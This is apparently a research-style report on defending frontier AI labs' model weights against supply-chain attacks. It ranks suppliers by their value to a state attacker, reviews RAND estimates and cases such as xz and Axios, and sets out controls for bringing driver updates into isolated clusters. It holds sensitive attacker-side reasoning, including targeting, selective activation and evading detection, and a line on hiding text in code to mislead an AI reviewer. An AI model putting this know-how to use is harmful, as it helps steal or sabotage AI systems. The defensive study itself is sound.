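Suppliers that share no components can still be compromised by a common cause. They may employ the same contractor, trust the same login service or have the same owner. One attacker may use a new technique against all of them in the same month. A list of separate company names is therefore very little evidence that the suppliers are independent.

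### The cost of defending several stacks

Each additional supplier brings its own drivers, firmware, accounts and security bulletins, and the lab needs people who understand them. Schneier thought running two systems would cost less than twice as much as running one, since some knowledge applies to both, but that using a single system would still save a significant amount.

If the lab can't hire more people, splitting its security team between two suppliers may leave both less well defended. In the model, if the split raised each supplier's yearly risk from 2% to 3%, the chance of theft with readable copies at both would rise from 4% to 5.9%. The chance of losing both services would be 0.09%, still far below the 2% risk with one supplier. A lab that cares mainly about continuity might accept the higher risk of theft, but a lab trying to protect its weights would be worse off, because the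 second supplier would add another copy to steal and weaken the defences around both.

When customers share one product, experts can also prepare one careful configuration for all of them, and every customer benefits when somebody finds and fixes a flaw. Large cloud providers make a similar argument for their specialist security teams. But wide use doesn't guarantee close examination. Wiz found the first serious flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit only after many companies had installed it, and hardly anybody had been checking xz's release archives.

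Geer and colleagues also doubted that a dominant supplier would keep its product simple enough to examine. They accused Microsoft of tying its programs together to make them hard to replace, which added complexity and therefore flaws. They wanted the company to publish its interfaces so that competitors could build substitutes. That remedy doesn't require every customer to run two products. A lab could put most of its effort into defending one supplier's system while staying able to switch to another if the first failed.

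## How a state attacker would rank shared suppliers

A lab's security team cannot examine every supplier equally closely, so it has to decide which ones need the strongest defences. One way is to ask which would be most useful to a state attacker. The answer depends on what the state wants and on whether the lab rents or owns its machines.

### Six criteria

- Reach is the number of frontier labs that a compromise of the supplier could affect.
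- Privilege is what the supplier's software or staff could read or change at each lab.
- Difficulty of entry is the time, skill and money an attacker needs to gain control of something the supplier publishes or operates.
- Chance of detection is how likely somebody is to notice before the attacker has finished.
- Persistence is how long the access lasts, including after updates and password changes.
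- Victim selection is the attacker's ability to act against chosen customers and leave the others alone.

High reach, privilege, persistence and victim selection attract an attacker, while difficult entry and a high chance of detection deter one. The table gives the nearest public case for each rating. "J" marks ratings that rest on judgement because the case is too indirect to settle them.

| Criterion | Chip vendors | Clouds | Frameworks | Build services | Small open-source components |
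|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | High: five of the six labs compared earlier use NVIDIA | Medium: no cloud is known to host every lab | Medium: Google trains Gemini with JAX, not PyTorch | High (J): CircleCI held many companies' secrets, but the labs' use of it is unknown | High: nearly every version of Linux includes xz |
| Privilege | High: toolkit flaws gave control of host machines | High: Storm-0558 could open nearly any Exchange Online mailbox | High (J): a fake Triton package could copy users' login keys | Medium: tj-actions leaked keys, not weights | High: xz's library ran inside the login service |
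| Difficulty of entry | High (J): Lapsus$ stole files but altered no known release | High (J): Storm-0558 needed both a key and a software flaw | Medium: researchers took over PyTorch's test machines | Low: CircleCI's breach began with one laptop | Low: attackers took over one Axios maintainer's account |
| Chance of detection | Low (J): no known case, but customers cannot read GPU firmware | Low: a customer noticed Storm-0558 before Microsoft did | High (J): the fake Triton package lasted about five days | Medium: 13 days at CircleCI, 60 at Codecov | Medium: 34 days for xz, hours for Axios |
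| Persistence | High (J): altered firmware outlasted a customer's rental at IBM | Medium: Microsoft could revoke the stolen key | Medium (J): Debian still shipped one PyTorch version after ten months | Low: CircleCI's customers could replace stolen keys | High (J): xz came within weeks of a long-term Ubuntu release |
| Victim selection | Medium (J): US agents reportedly altered equipment bound for Syria | High: Storm-0558 read mail at only 22 organisations | Medium (J): no framework case, but xz shows that code can be selective | High: the tj-actions attacker prepared a version for Coinbase | High: only one private key could open xz's backdoor |

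Eleven of the 30 ratings are judgements. Eight of those concern chip vendors and frameworks, because no attacker is publicly known to have altered a stable release from either. The ratings for small components apply only to those that privileged programs load, since most open-source packages have far less access.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a high score on one criterion cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a supplier with no path to the model weights is useless to an attacker who wants to steal them, however many customers it has.

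### How the order changes with the aim

The next table gives an order for each aim, and all of it is judgement. It assumes a lab that rents its training machines.

| Aim | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Clouds | Small components | Chip vendors | Frameworks | Build services |
| Learning research secrets | Build services | Clouds | Small components | Frameworks | Chip vendors |
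| Sabotaging training | Chip vendors | Frameworks | Small components | Build services | Clouds |
| Causing disruption | Clouds | Chip vendors | Small components | Frameworks | Build services |

A state attacker who wants to copy model weights would rank a cloud provider first, because the provider may store the weights, run the network they would be sent over and know which customer is which. NVIDIA's driver runs closer to the weights, but malicious code in it would still have to get terabytes of data past the lab's network limits. If the lab keeps the weights in its own data centre, cloud providers drop out of this ranking and small privileged components move to the top.

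A state attacker seeking research secrets would rank build services first because they handle a lab's code and often hold keys to more of it. Clouds would come second because they also carry staff email and files. Through a chip vendor's software, the attacker could observe a calculation but would not find the notes explaining why the researchers chose it or which alternatives failed.

To sabotage AI models, the attacker needs to change their arithmetic without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's mathematical libraries do much of that arithmetic, and they are mostly closed-source. PyTorch would be almost as useful to the attacker, but its code is public.

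Being detected or losing access hardly matters to an attacker whose goal is disruption. An intruder in a cloud's control plane could delete machines, and a bad driver could crash them, much as CrowdStrike's update did.

Small components rank second or third in every row, so a lab that doesn't know what an attacker would want has good reason to examine them early.

### Why a small component can outrank a famous vendor

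A component can have high privileges and still be easy to take over, because its privileges come from the program that loads it, not from how well its maintainers can protect it. The xz library ran with administrator rights on affected servers, but its security depended on one tired volunteer. NVIDIA's driver has similar power, but an attacker would have to get past a large company's security staff and signing systems.

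There are also many small components to try. Suppose a state approaches ten suitable projects and has an independent 20% chance of gaining control of each. Its chance of getting at least one is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The defender has to protect all ten and may not know which ten they are. Generative AI could make such attempts easier. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* warns that attackers can now produce convincing code, documentation and project histories, and invent maintainers to go with them. Jia Tan spent more than two years building a reputation, and software could now help several false contributors do the same at once.

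A famous vendor still has advantages for the attacker. Customers expect its updates and often install them promptly, while a change to an obscure library may take years to reach a cluster, or never reach one.

### When reach becomes a drawback

Reach helps an attacker who wants as many victims as possible. For a spy, every extra victim is another chance of discovery, because one customer's warning can alert all the others. If *n* customers run the malicious code and each has an independent chance *q* of noticing it, the chance that nobody notices is:

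(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1%, an operation with five victims stays hidden 99.5% of the time. With 1,000 victims the figure is 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000.

The spy can avoid this trade-off by compromising a widely used supplier but acting against only a few of its customers. The SolarWinds attackers did this, pursuing only some of the organisations that installed their altered update. People may still discover the code on machines where it does nothing harmful, as they did when xz's backdoor slowed down logins.

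AWS describes newer ways for attackers to be selective. Some packages are harmless when published but fetch instructions from a server the attacker controls, so the attacker can activate them later without releasing a new version. Some of those servers send the malicious code only to certain machines and a harmless file to everyone else. Both methods need an outside connection, so they would work much better on a developer's laptop than in an isolated cluster.

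### RAND's estimates of what attackers can do

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top states' highest priorities). It scores each way of attacking a company from 1 to 5 at each level. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%.

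| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside code it builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising vendors with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
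| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Most amateurs couldn't compromise services, equipment or outside code, but a good criminal group would likely succeed, which fits what TeamPCP did in 2026. RAND rated vendors with access to information as harder targets, giving OC3 attackers a 20–40% chance. The breach at Mercor suggests that this estimate may have been too low, at least for vendors that hold research secrets. A group can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance, three independent attempts have about a 66% chance of at least one success.

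For these scores, RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences, and it counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if many steps remained. The scores therefore do not mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier lab's weights through a supplier. They are also rounded impressions of the experts' opinions, which varied widely on supply-chain attacks. The experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

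The scores also cannot rank suppliers for a state attacker. A single score covers all services and equipment, including GPUs, operating systems and build services. OC4 and OC5 both have the maximum score in this category, so the scores don't indicate whether a chip vendor would be easier to compromise than a build service.

RAND's later report on research secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists 44 attack methods, 38 from the 2024 framework and six new ones, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation. Four concern the supply chain, including the use of front companies that pose as suppliers or research partners.

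The experts consulted for the later report thought even amateurs (OC1) could carry out software supply-chain attacks, whereas the 2024 report gave amateurs the lowest score. The difference may be partly due to the target, because a stolen laptop password can lead to a research secret more easily than to terabytes of weights. The open-source packages that most AI development relies on are also easy to tamper with. The experts thought hardware attacks were much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack physical access and relationships with manufacturers, both of which are easier for a state to get.

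These ratings come from just twenty experts. Only one is listed as a specialist in supply-chain attacks, compared with three in human intelligence (spying through people).

### What states are publicly said to have done

Amazon has linked four compromised JavaScript packages to one North Korean group. The announcement, on 29 July 2026, was the first to connect them publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks*. AWS gives this sequence:

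| Date | Package | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | typo-crypto | Few downloads; Amazon thinks it was a test |
| September 2025 | debug and chalk | About one in ten cloud environments affected within two hours, by Wiz's estimate |
| March 2026 | Axios | Malicious versions of one of the most widely used JavaScript libraries |

The group got into debug, chalk and Axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer. Amazon based its attribution on shared techniques, reused code and the servers that controlled the malware, and has only medium confidence in it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep argues that attribution is best left to governments and law enforcement, and that defenders gain more from knowing an attacker's likely techniques than its nationality.

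Amazon believes the group wanted money. That would explain why it chose very popular packages and accepted that people would discover the attacks quickly. These cases support rating small components as easy to enter, but they are weak evidence of how a state would go after model weights.

Operations aimed at intelligence or sabotage have been narrower. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite several:

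- The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption equipment to other governments.
- The attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, set up front companies and attacked five vendors first.
- The US National Security Agency reportedly intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's state telecommunications company, added malware and sent them on.

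In the Crypto AG case, the attackers owned the supplier, so they didn't need to break in. Intercepting a shipment also avoids breaking into the manufacturer, and it affects only the customer who ordered the equipment. A lab could therefore receive altered hardware even if the vendor's own security was excellent. Together with Storm-0558's theft of email, these cases suggest that a state seeking model weights would value privileged access and the ability to choose its victims more than the number of customers it could reach.

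### The cases nobody caught

These operations all became public, but the most successful operations may never do so. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never been publicly revealed. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

This objection most weakens the ratings for detection and persistence, which depend on how known cases ended and so probably understate attackers' skill. The error may also vary by supplier, because a backdoor in open code such as xz is easier to trace than one in closed firmware. Chip vendors and clouds could therefore deserve a higher rank than public cases suggest, and small components a lower one.

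The ratings for reach and privilege are much more reliable because they depend mainly on who uses the software and what it can do once installed. A lab can check both for itself without waiting for an attack.

### Would an insider be cheaper?

A state that wants one lab's secrets may not need to go through a supplier. It could bribe an employee, get an agent hired or break in directly. The experts in the 2026 RAND report consistently ranked human intelligence above every other kind of threat, partly because some research secrets are short enough to tell someone in conversation.

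For an OC4 operation, RAND's 2024 scores are 4 for bribery and 5 for compromising services or outside code, so they do not show that insiders are generally an easier route. But the scores rate the chance of success, not the cost, and an insider who already works with the weights may be much closer to them than a compromised package would be.

The number of labs a state wants to reach matters too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a direct operation costs $10 million per lab, while compromising a shared supplier costs $30 million plus $3 million for each lab the attacker then enters.

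| Labs targeted | Direct operations | Through a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $42 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $45 million |

Going through the supplier is cheaper only if the attacker targets at least five labs. But RAND points out that states keep tools and access they can reuse. If an agency had already compromised the supplier for another purpose, the $30 million would already be spent, and reaching even one lab would cost $3 million instead of $10 million.

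The choice is also less clear-cut because suppliers have insiders too. Jia Tan became one at xz. The North Korean group that Amazon identified has also taken part in the country's schemes to place remote IT workers in foreign companies, according to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*. Someone applying to a small supplier might face weaker checks than someone applying to a frontier lab.

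A state might use insiders or attack a lab directly, which is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on suppliers. This matters much less for the order among suppliers, because a lab still has to decide which of them to trust with privileged access. Despite both objections, there is still a case for examining clouds and small privileged components early, largely because of what they can reach inside a lab. The objections do leave the exact order uncertain, especially the relative position of chip vendors and small components.

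## Controlling vendor updates into high-security clusters

A closed cluster has no connection to outside networks, so staff have to bring in vendor updates. This lets the lab examine each update before it gets near the model weights, but it delays security fixes.

### One driver update, step by step

A careful lab that wants to install a new NVIDIA GPU driver on a closed cluster might take eight steps, from downloading the driver to planning how to remove it.

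A computer outside the cluster downloads the driver into a staging area, a separate network where files wait until staff have checked them. Staging keeps unchecked files out of the cluster but doesn't make them safer. An attacker who controls the download site might send this lab a different file from the one other customers receive. Staff can look for that by downloading a second copy through an unrelated network and comparing the two. The comparison won't help if every customer receives the same malicious file.

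Next, staff check NVIDIA's signature and compare the file's hash with one from a separate source. These checks catch a damaged download or a file altered after NVIDIA signed it, but not malicious code already present at signing. The lab then pins the driver to that hash so every later step uses the same file. It also has to pin everything else the installer downloads.

Scanners then compare the files with known malware, and staff list what has changed since the previous driver, such as a new background service. Scanning catches reused malware and careless additions, but malware written for one target may match nothing on record. An attacker can also hide text in code to mislead an AI model that reviews it, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes. This draft standard for protecting labs from the most capable states would have labs record which version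 of a detector screened each item, so that staff can rescan it when detectors improve.

The lab installs a new driver on test machines that have the same GPUs as the cluster but no valuable weights or keys. It runs a short training job under the old and new drivers and compares the results, speed and attempted network connections. These tests catch crashes, slowdowns and poorly hidden malware, but they miss code that activates only on a certain date, in a much larger job or for a particular customer. A legitimate update can also change the results slightly, which makes subtle sabotage harder to detect.

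Two people must then approve the update, so that one dishonest employee or stolen account can't let it in. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October 2026 used stolen tokens both to submit a change and to approve it, so each approver needs a separate login that the other cannot use. Two honest approvers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same test report.

The approved file enters the cluster through a one-way link, which is hardware that carries data in but not out. It then goes to an offline mirror, an internal copy of approved software. Machines in the cluster install only files that come from the mirror and carry the lab's own signature, so someone who stole NVIDIA's signing key would still have to get past the lab's checks. Malicious code also cannot use the link to fetch further instructions or send data out. The link does not stop malicious code that works without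 outside contact, and anyone who controls both the mirror and the lab's signing key can reach every machine in the cluster.

Installation starts with a small group of machines, because some faults are too rare to show up in a test. Suppose a bad driver has a 0.1% chance of crashing each machine on any day. The chance of seeing at least one crash in three days is:

1 − 0.999³ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of machines. The chance is about 26% with 100 machines and about 95% with 1,000. Gradual installation protects much less against theft, because an attacker may need only one machine to reach the weights. The first groups should therefore be machines that don't handle the weights.

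If something goes wrong, the lab rolls back to the previous driver, kept on the mirror. Rolling back repairs most faults, but it cannot recover stolen data, and it brings back any flaws the new driver fixed. It also may not remove an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. A rollback replaces the firmware that comes with the driver, but not firmware stored permanently on the GPU or the server's management controller.

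### Checking code that only the vendor can build

None of these steps shows that the driver matches its source code. For open-source software, a lab can check this with reproducible builds. If several people compile the source and all get the published file, an attacker could have tampered with that file only by compromising all of their build machines, or the source or tools they shared.

A lab can rebuild NVIDIA's open kernel driver, but not its closed firmware or most of CUDA. Even if NVIDIA published the firmware's source, a lab could not run its own build, because the GPU would still reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature. Thiergart and colleagues would make this signature check compulsory. The check stops an intruder with full control of the server from replacing the firmware, but it leaves NVIDIA as the only organisation that can fix it.

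NVIDIA could let outside examiners rebuild the firmware in a secure room and compare everything except the signature with the published file. Customers would have to trust the examiners and the source code they were shown, but the comparison would probably reveal tampering by an attacker who had compromised only NVIDIA's build machines. Without such an arrangement, a lab can study the finished firmware, but this is slow and may miss a well-hidden change.

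Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. If the customer refuses packages without a valid record, provenance helps against someone who uploads a package directly with a stolen publishing key, as LiteLLM's attackers did in March 2026. It doesn't help if the source is malicious or the attacker controls the build system that signs the record. With closed software, the customer can use provenance to confirm that NVIDIA's build system produced the file, but cannot inspect what went into it.

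After installation, the lab can use hardware attestation to withhold the weights from any machine that lacks an important fix or has booted altered firmware. Each approved update therefore needs a matching change to the list of accepted measurements.

Today's chips also fall short of the SL5 draft's recommendations for this kind of protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, but they want the accelerator itself to control both. They advise labs to negotiate with chip vendors during the design phase, because such features take years to develop.

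### A seven-day delay against the known cases

A release-age delay gives other people time to discover a malicious release before the lab installs it. If discovery takes *T* days and the lab waits *D* days, the lab is exposed for:

max(0, T − D)

The table applies a seven-day delay to the earlier cases.

| Case | Time until discovery or removal | Would the delay have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes |
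| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About two hours | Yes |
| Axios, March 2026 | A few hours | Yes |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | About 21 hours | Only if moving a tag restarted the wait |
| False Triton package, December 2022 | About five days | Yes, with about two days to spare |
| xz 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | No; 27 days of exposure would have remained |
| Codecov, 2021 | 60 days | No; up to 53 days would have remained |

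The delay works well against criminals who publish malicious updates openly and expect to be caught within hours. But even a 30-day delay would have ended four days before the xz backdoor was discovered.

A delay rule that looked only at a version's original date would have let through the moved tags at tj-actions, and it would not have caught the change to Codecov's script, which had no release to delay. Pinning covers both cases because the lab can start the wait from the day a new hash first appears.

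Delaying an update helps only if someone else installs or examines it first. Callum McMahon found the malicious LiteLLM release in March because he had installed it. If every user had waited a week, he would have found it a week later. Security companies examine new packages without waiting for customers, as they did with Tensorlake's, so widespread delays would weaken detection by users but leave automated detection largely intact. An attacker could respond by publishing code that does nothing suspicious for its first week.

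A lab can lengthen the delay for the most privileged components. Waiting five weeks to install a routine driver release would avoid a backdoor that took as long to find as the one in xz, but that would be much too long for a driver that fixes a serious flaw.

### What a late fix can cost

A security fix can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then look for customers who haven't updated. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that exploitation can begin within hours of a flaw's disclosure. Tenable sells software for managing vulnerabilities, but CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, is also concerned and expects that AI may further shorten the time between a fix's release and attacks on the flaw.

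The exact speed of exploitation is harder to establish. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, but they give no unit, so the figure is unusable. The evidence about defenders is clearer. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, so a seven-day wait would not be the main reason for a late fix at a typical organisation.

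In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. The deadline depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

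There are 16 possible combinations of answers. Tenable groups the resulting deadlines as follows.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Known exploitation and total control | Three days, with a check for signs of a break-in |
| Some other severe cases, such as an exposed machine with an automatable flaw that gives total control | Three days |
| Most other known exploited flaws, and several other high-risk cases | 14 days |
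| Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable flaw giving partial control of a machine that is not exposed | 60 days |
| None of the four risk factors | The next scheduled system upgrade |

The first row matters most for a closed cluster, because it applies whether or not the machine is exposed to the internet. If a driver flaw gave attackers total control and they were exploiting it elsewhere, an agency would have three days to fix it, even on an isolated machine. A strict seven-day delay would miss that deadline by four days.

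The directive requires only some fixes within three days. CyberScoop reports that CISA found only 1% of vulnerabilities at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than this suggests and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The deadlines took effect only on 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

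Frontier labs are not federal agencies, so the directive does not bind them directly, but their cloud providers may have to follow similar rules. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, made matching rules compulsory for certified services from the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers may sometimes reduce the danger instead of fully fixing the flaw, for example by making the vulnerable system unreachable from the internet. This partly supports a slower update schedule for closed clusters, though an intruder already inside could still exploit the flaw.

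A lab can compare the two risks directly. Let *p* be the chance that an update is malicious and that somebody will discover this during the wait, and *q* the chance that an attacker will exploit the unfixed flaw during the same time. If the two kinds of attack would do equal harm, waiting is safer when:

p > q

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000. On a gateway that faces the internet, *q* might be 1 in 100, so the lab should install the fix at once. On an isolated training machine that runs only approved code, *q* might be 1 in 100,000, and waiting would be the safer choice. These numbers are invented, but they show why using the same delay for every machine would be a mistake.

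### Separate routes for routine releases and urgent fixes

A lab could have a slow route for routine releases and a fast one for urgent fixes, and require the same signature checks and two-person approval on both.

| | Routine release | Urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | New features, ordinary bug fixes, flaws that nobody can reach in this cluster | A serious flaw that an attacker could reach, especially one already in use |
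| Waiting time | Seven days, or several weeks for privileged components | None beyond the checks |
| Size of the change | A full new version | The smallest change that fixes the flaw |
| Testing | Full comparison of training results | A few hours of essential tests, with the rest afterwards |
| First machines | A small group without weights | Machines that run outside or untrusted code |
| Target | Next planned maintenance | Three days |

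Waiting and testing can happen at the same time. If the tests take five days, a seven-day delay adds only two.

The fast route needs its own safeguards, because an attacker can disguise a malicious release as a fix. Jia Tan did something similar with xz 5.6.1, which hid errors that the backdoor had caused. Before using the fast route, staff should confirm the flaw through a source other than the release itself, such as an independent researcher's report, and check whether a smaller change would be enough for now. The container toolkit flaws would justify the fast route on machines that ran untrusted containers, but the lab could instead stop those containers while it tested the fix.

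If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, installing the fix too quickly can destroy evidence, because restarting a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA recommends collecting that evidence and applying critical fixes within 24 hours of the flaw joining the list, then finishing a report on any break-in within 72 hours. A lab would need people on call who could collect evidence as well as install fixes, since the person who installs drivers may not know how to preserve a machine's memory.

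### What the draft standards require

Two drafts from 2026 cover parts of this problem. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with frontier labs, published version 0.1 of its standard in March. NIST published SP 800-239, its draft on AI data centres, in July.

| Subject | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Forbidden for the protected network | Expected; some high-security sites may limit data rates |
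| Code near the weights | Only tested, signed and approved code | Recommends hardware that verifies software before it runs |
| Checks before an update | Required, but the detailed guidance covers only accelerator hardware | No specific rule |
| Suppliers | Inventory, continuous assessment, and security terms passed on to subcontractors | Describes threats but leaves supply-chain security to separate work |
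| Human approval | Two people for privileged actions that the lab chooses | Final approval for critical actions |
| Deadline for security fixes | None | None |
| Release-age delay | None | None |

The SL5 draft is much stricter. It places the weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated areas within an already isolated network, and allows only code that has passed testing and been signed to run there. It also asks labs to screen suppliers' developers who work on critical components. Where the risk from a supplier is unacceptable, it suggests developing a custom version of the component and keeping the source code, build scripts and tests so that the lab can maintain it.

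The draft's gaps are partly deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and left most other controls for later versions. Those versions will build on a US Defense Department standard for cloud systems that hold classified information, so they may include rules for security fixes. For now, a lab could follow the draft and still choose its own deadline for installing a critical driver fix. Two-person approval is also optional for driver updates, because the draft specifically requires it only for operations on the model weights.

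The draft offers some protection if a malicious update gets through, because hardware would limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, regardless of what the software inside does. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days. The draft doesn't set a specific limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the lab's needs. A rate limit would do little to prevent sabotage or the theft of a short research secret.

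SP 800-239 is mainly an analysis of threats. Guo and Tomlinson mention the false Triton package and the dangers of management controllers, but they don't explain how a data centre should approve software or firmware updates. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft is voluntary for private companies but could later appear in government contracts.

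More detailed rules may follow. At a July 2026 workshop, NIST heard presentations on the SL5 draft, a separate RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for AI data-centre security from NIST's own AI centre. The workshop also included a session on supply chains. Until a specific standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs different controls.

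### What labs do, and the cost to research

Labs have published little about how they admit updates to training clusters. The controls OpenAI described after the Axios and TanStack incidents covered developers' machines and build services. An internal mirror could apply a release-age delay in one place instead of through settings on every laptop, as long as the laptops could not download packages from anywhere else.

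Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, though this does not mean that either lab endorses or follows it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5, and expects that on the present course AI will automate much of AI research before labs reach that level.

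The main objection to stricter controls is that they slow research. A fixed delay slows it less than it might seem, because releases arrive later but just as often. PyTorch's 2026 schedule averages one main release about every 52 days, so a lab with a seven-day delay could still use the newest version most of the time. A researcher who needs a new package today would notice the delay much more. If the approved route is too slow, people will ask for exceptions or find ways around the mirror, which would remove its protection.

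Rules about the weights are more disruptive. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher could not make a quick change to a training run there to see what happens. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the disruption by letting less thoroughly reviewed experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network. This helps with much of the work, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, but less with fine-tuning a model or studying its internal workings, which need direct access to the weights.

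No lab wants to accept these burdens while its competitors avoid them. The Task Force therefore proposes preparing labs to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Preparing early makes sense for buildings and chips, but software is harder to secure at short notice because controls on new updates do not remove malicious code that is already installed. A lab that waited would need to rebuild its systems from sources it had checked and replace any hardware whose firmware it could not verify.
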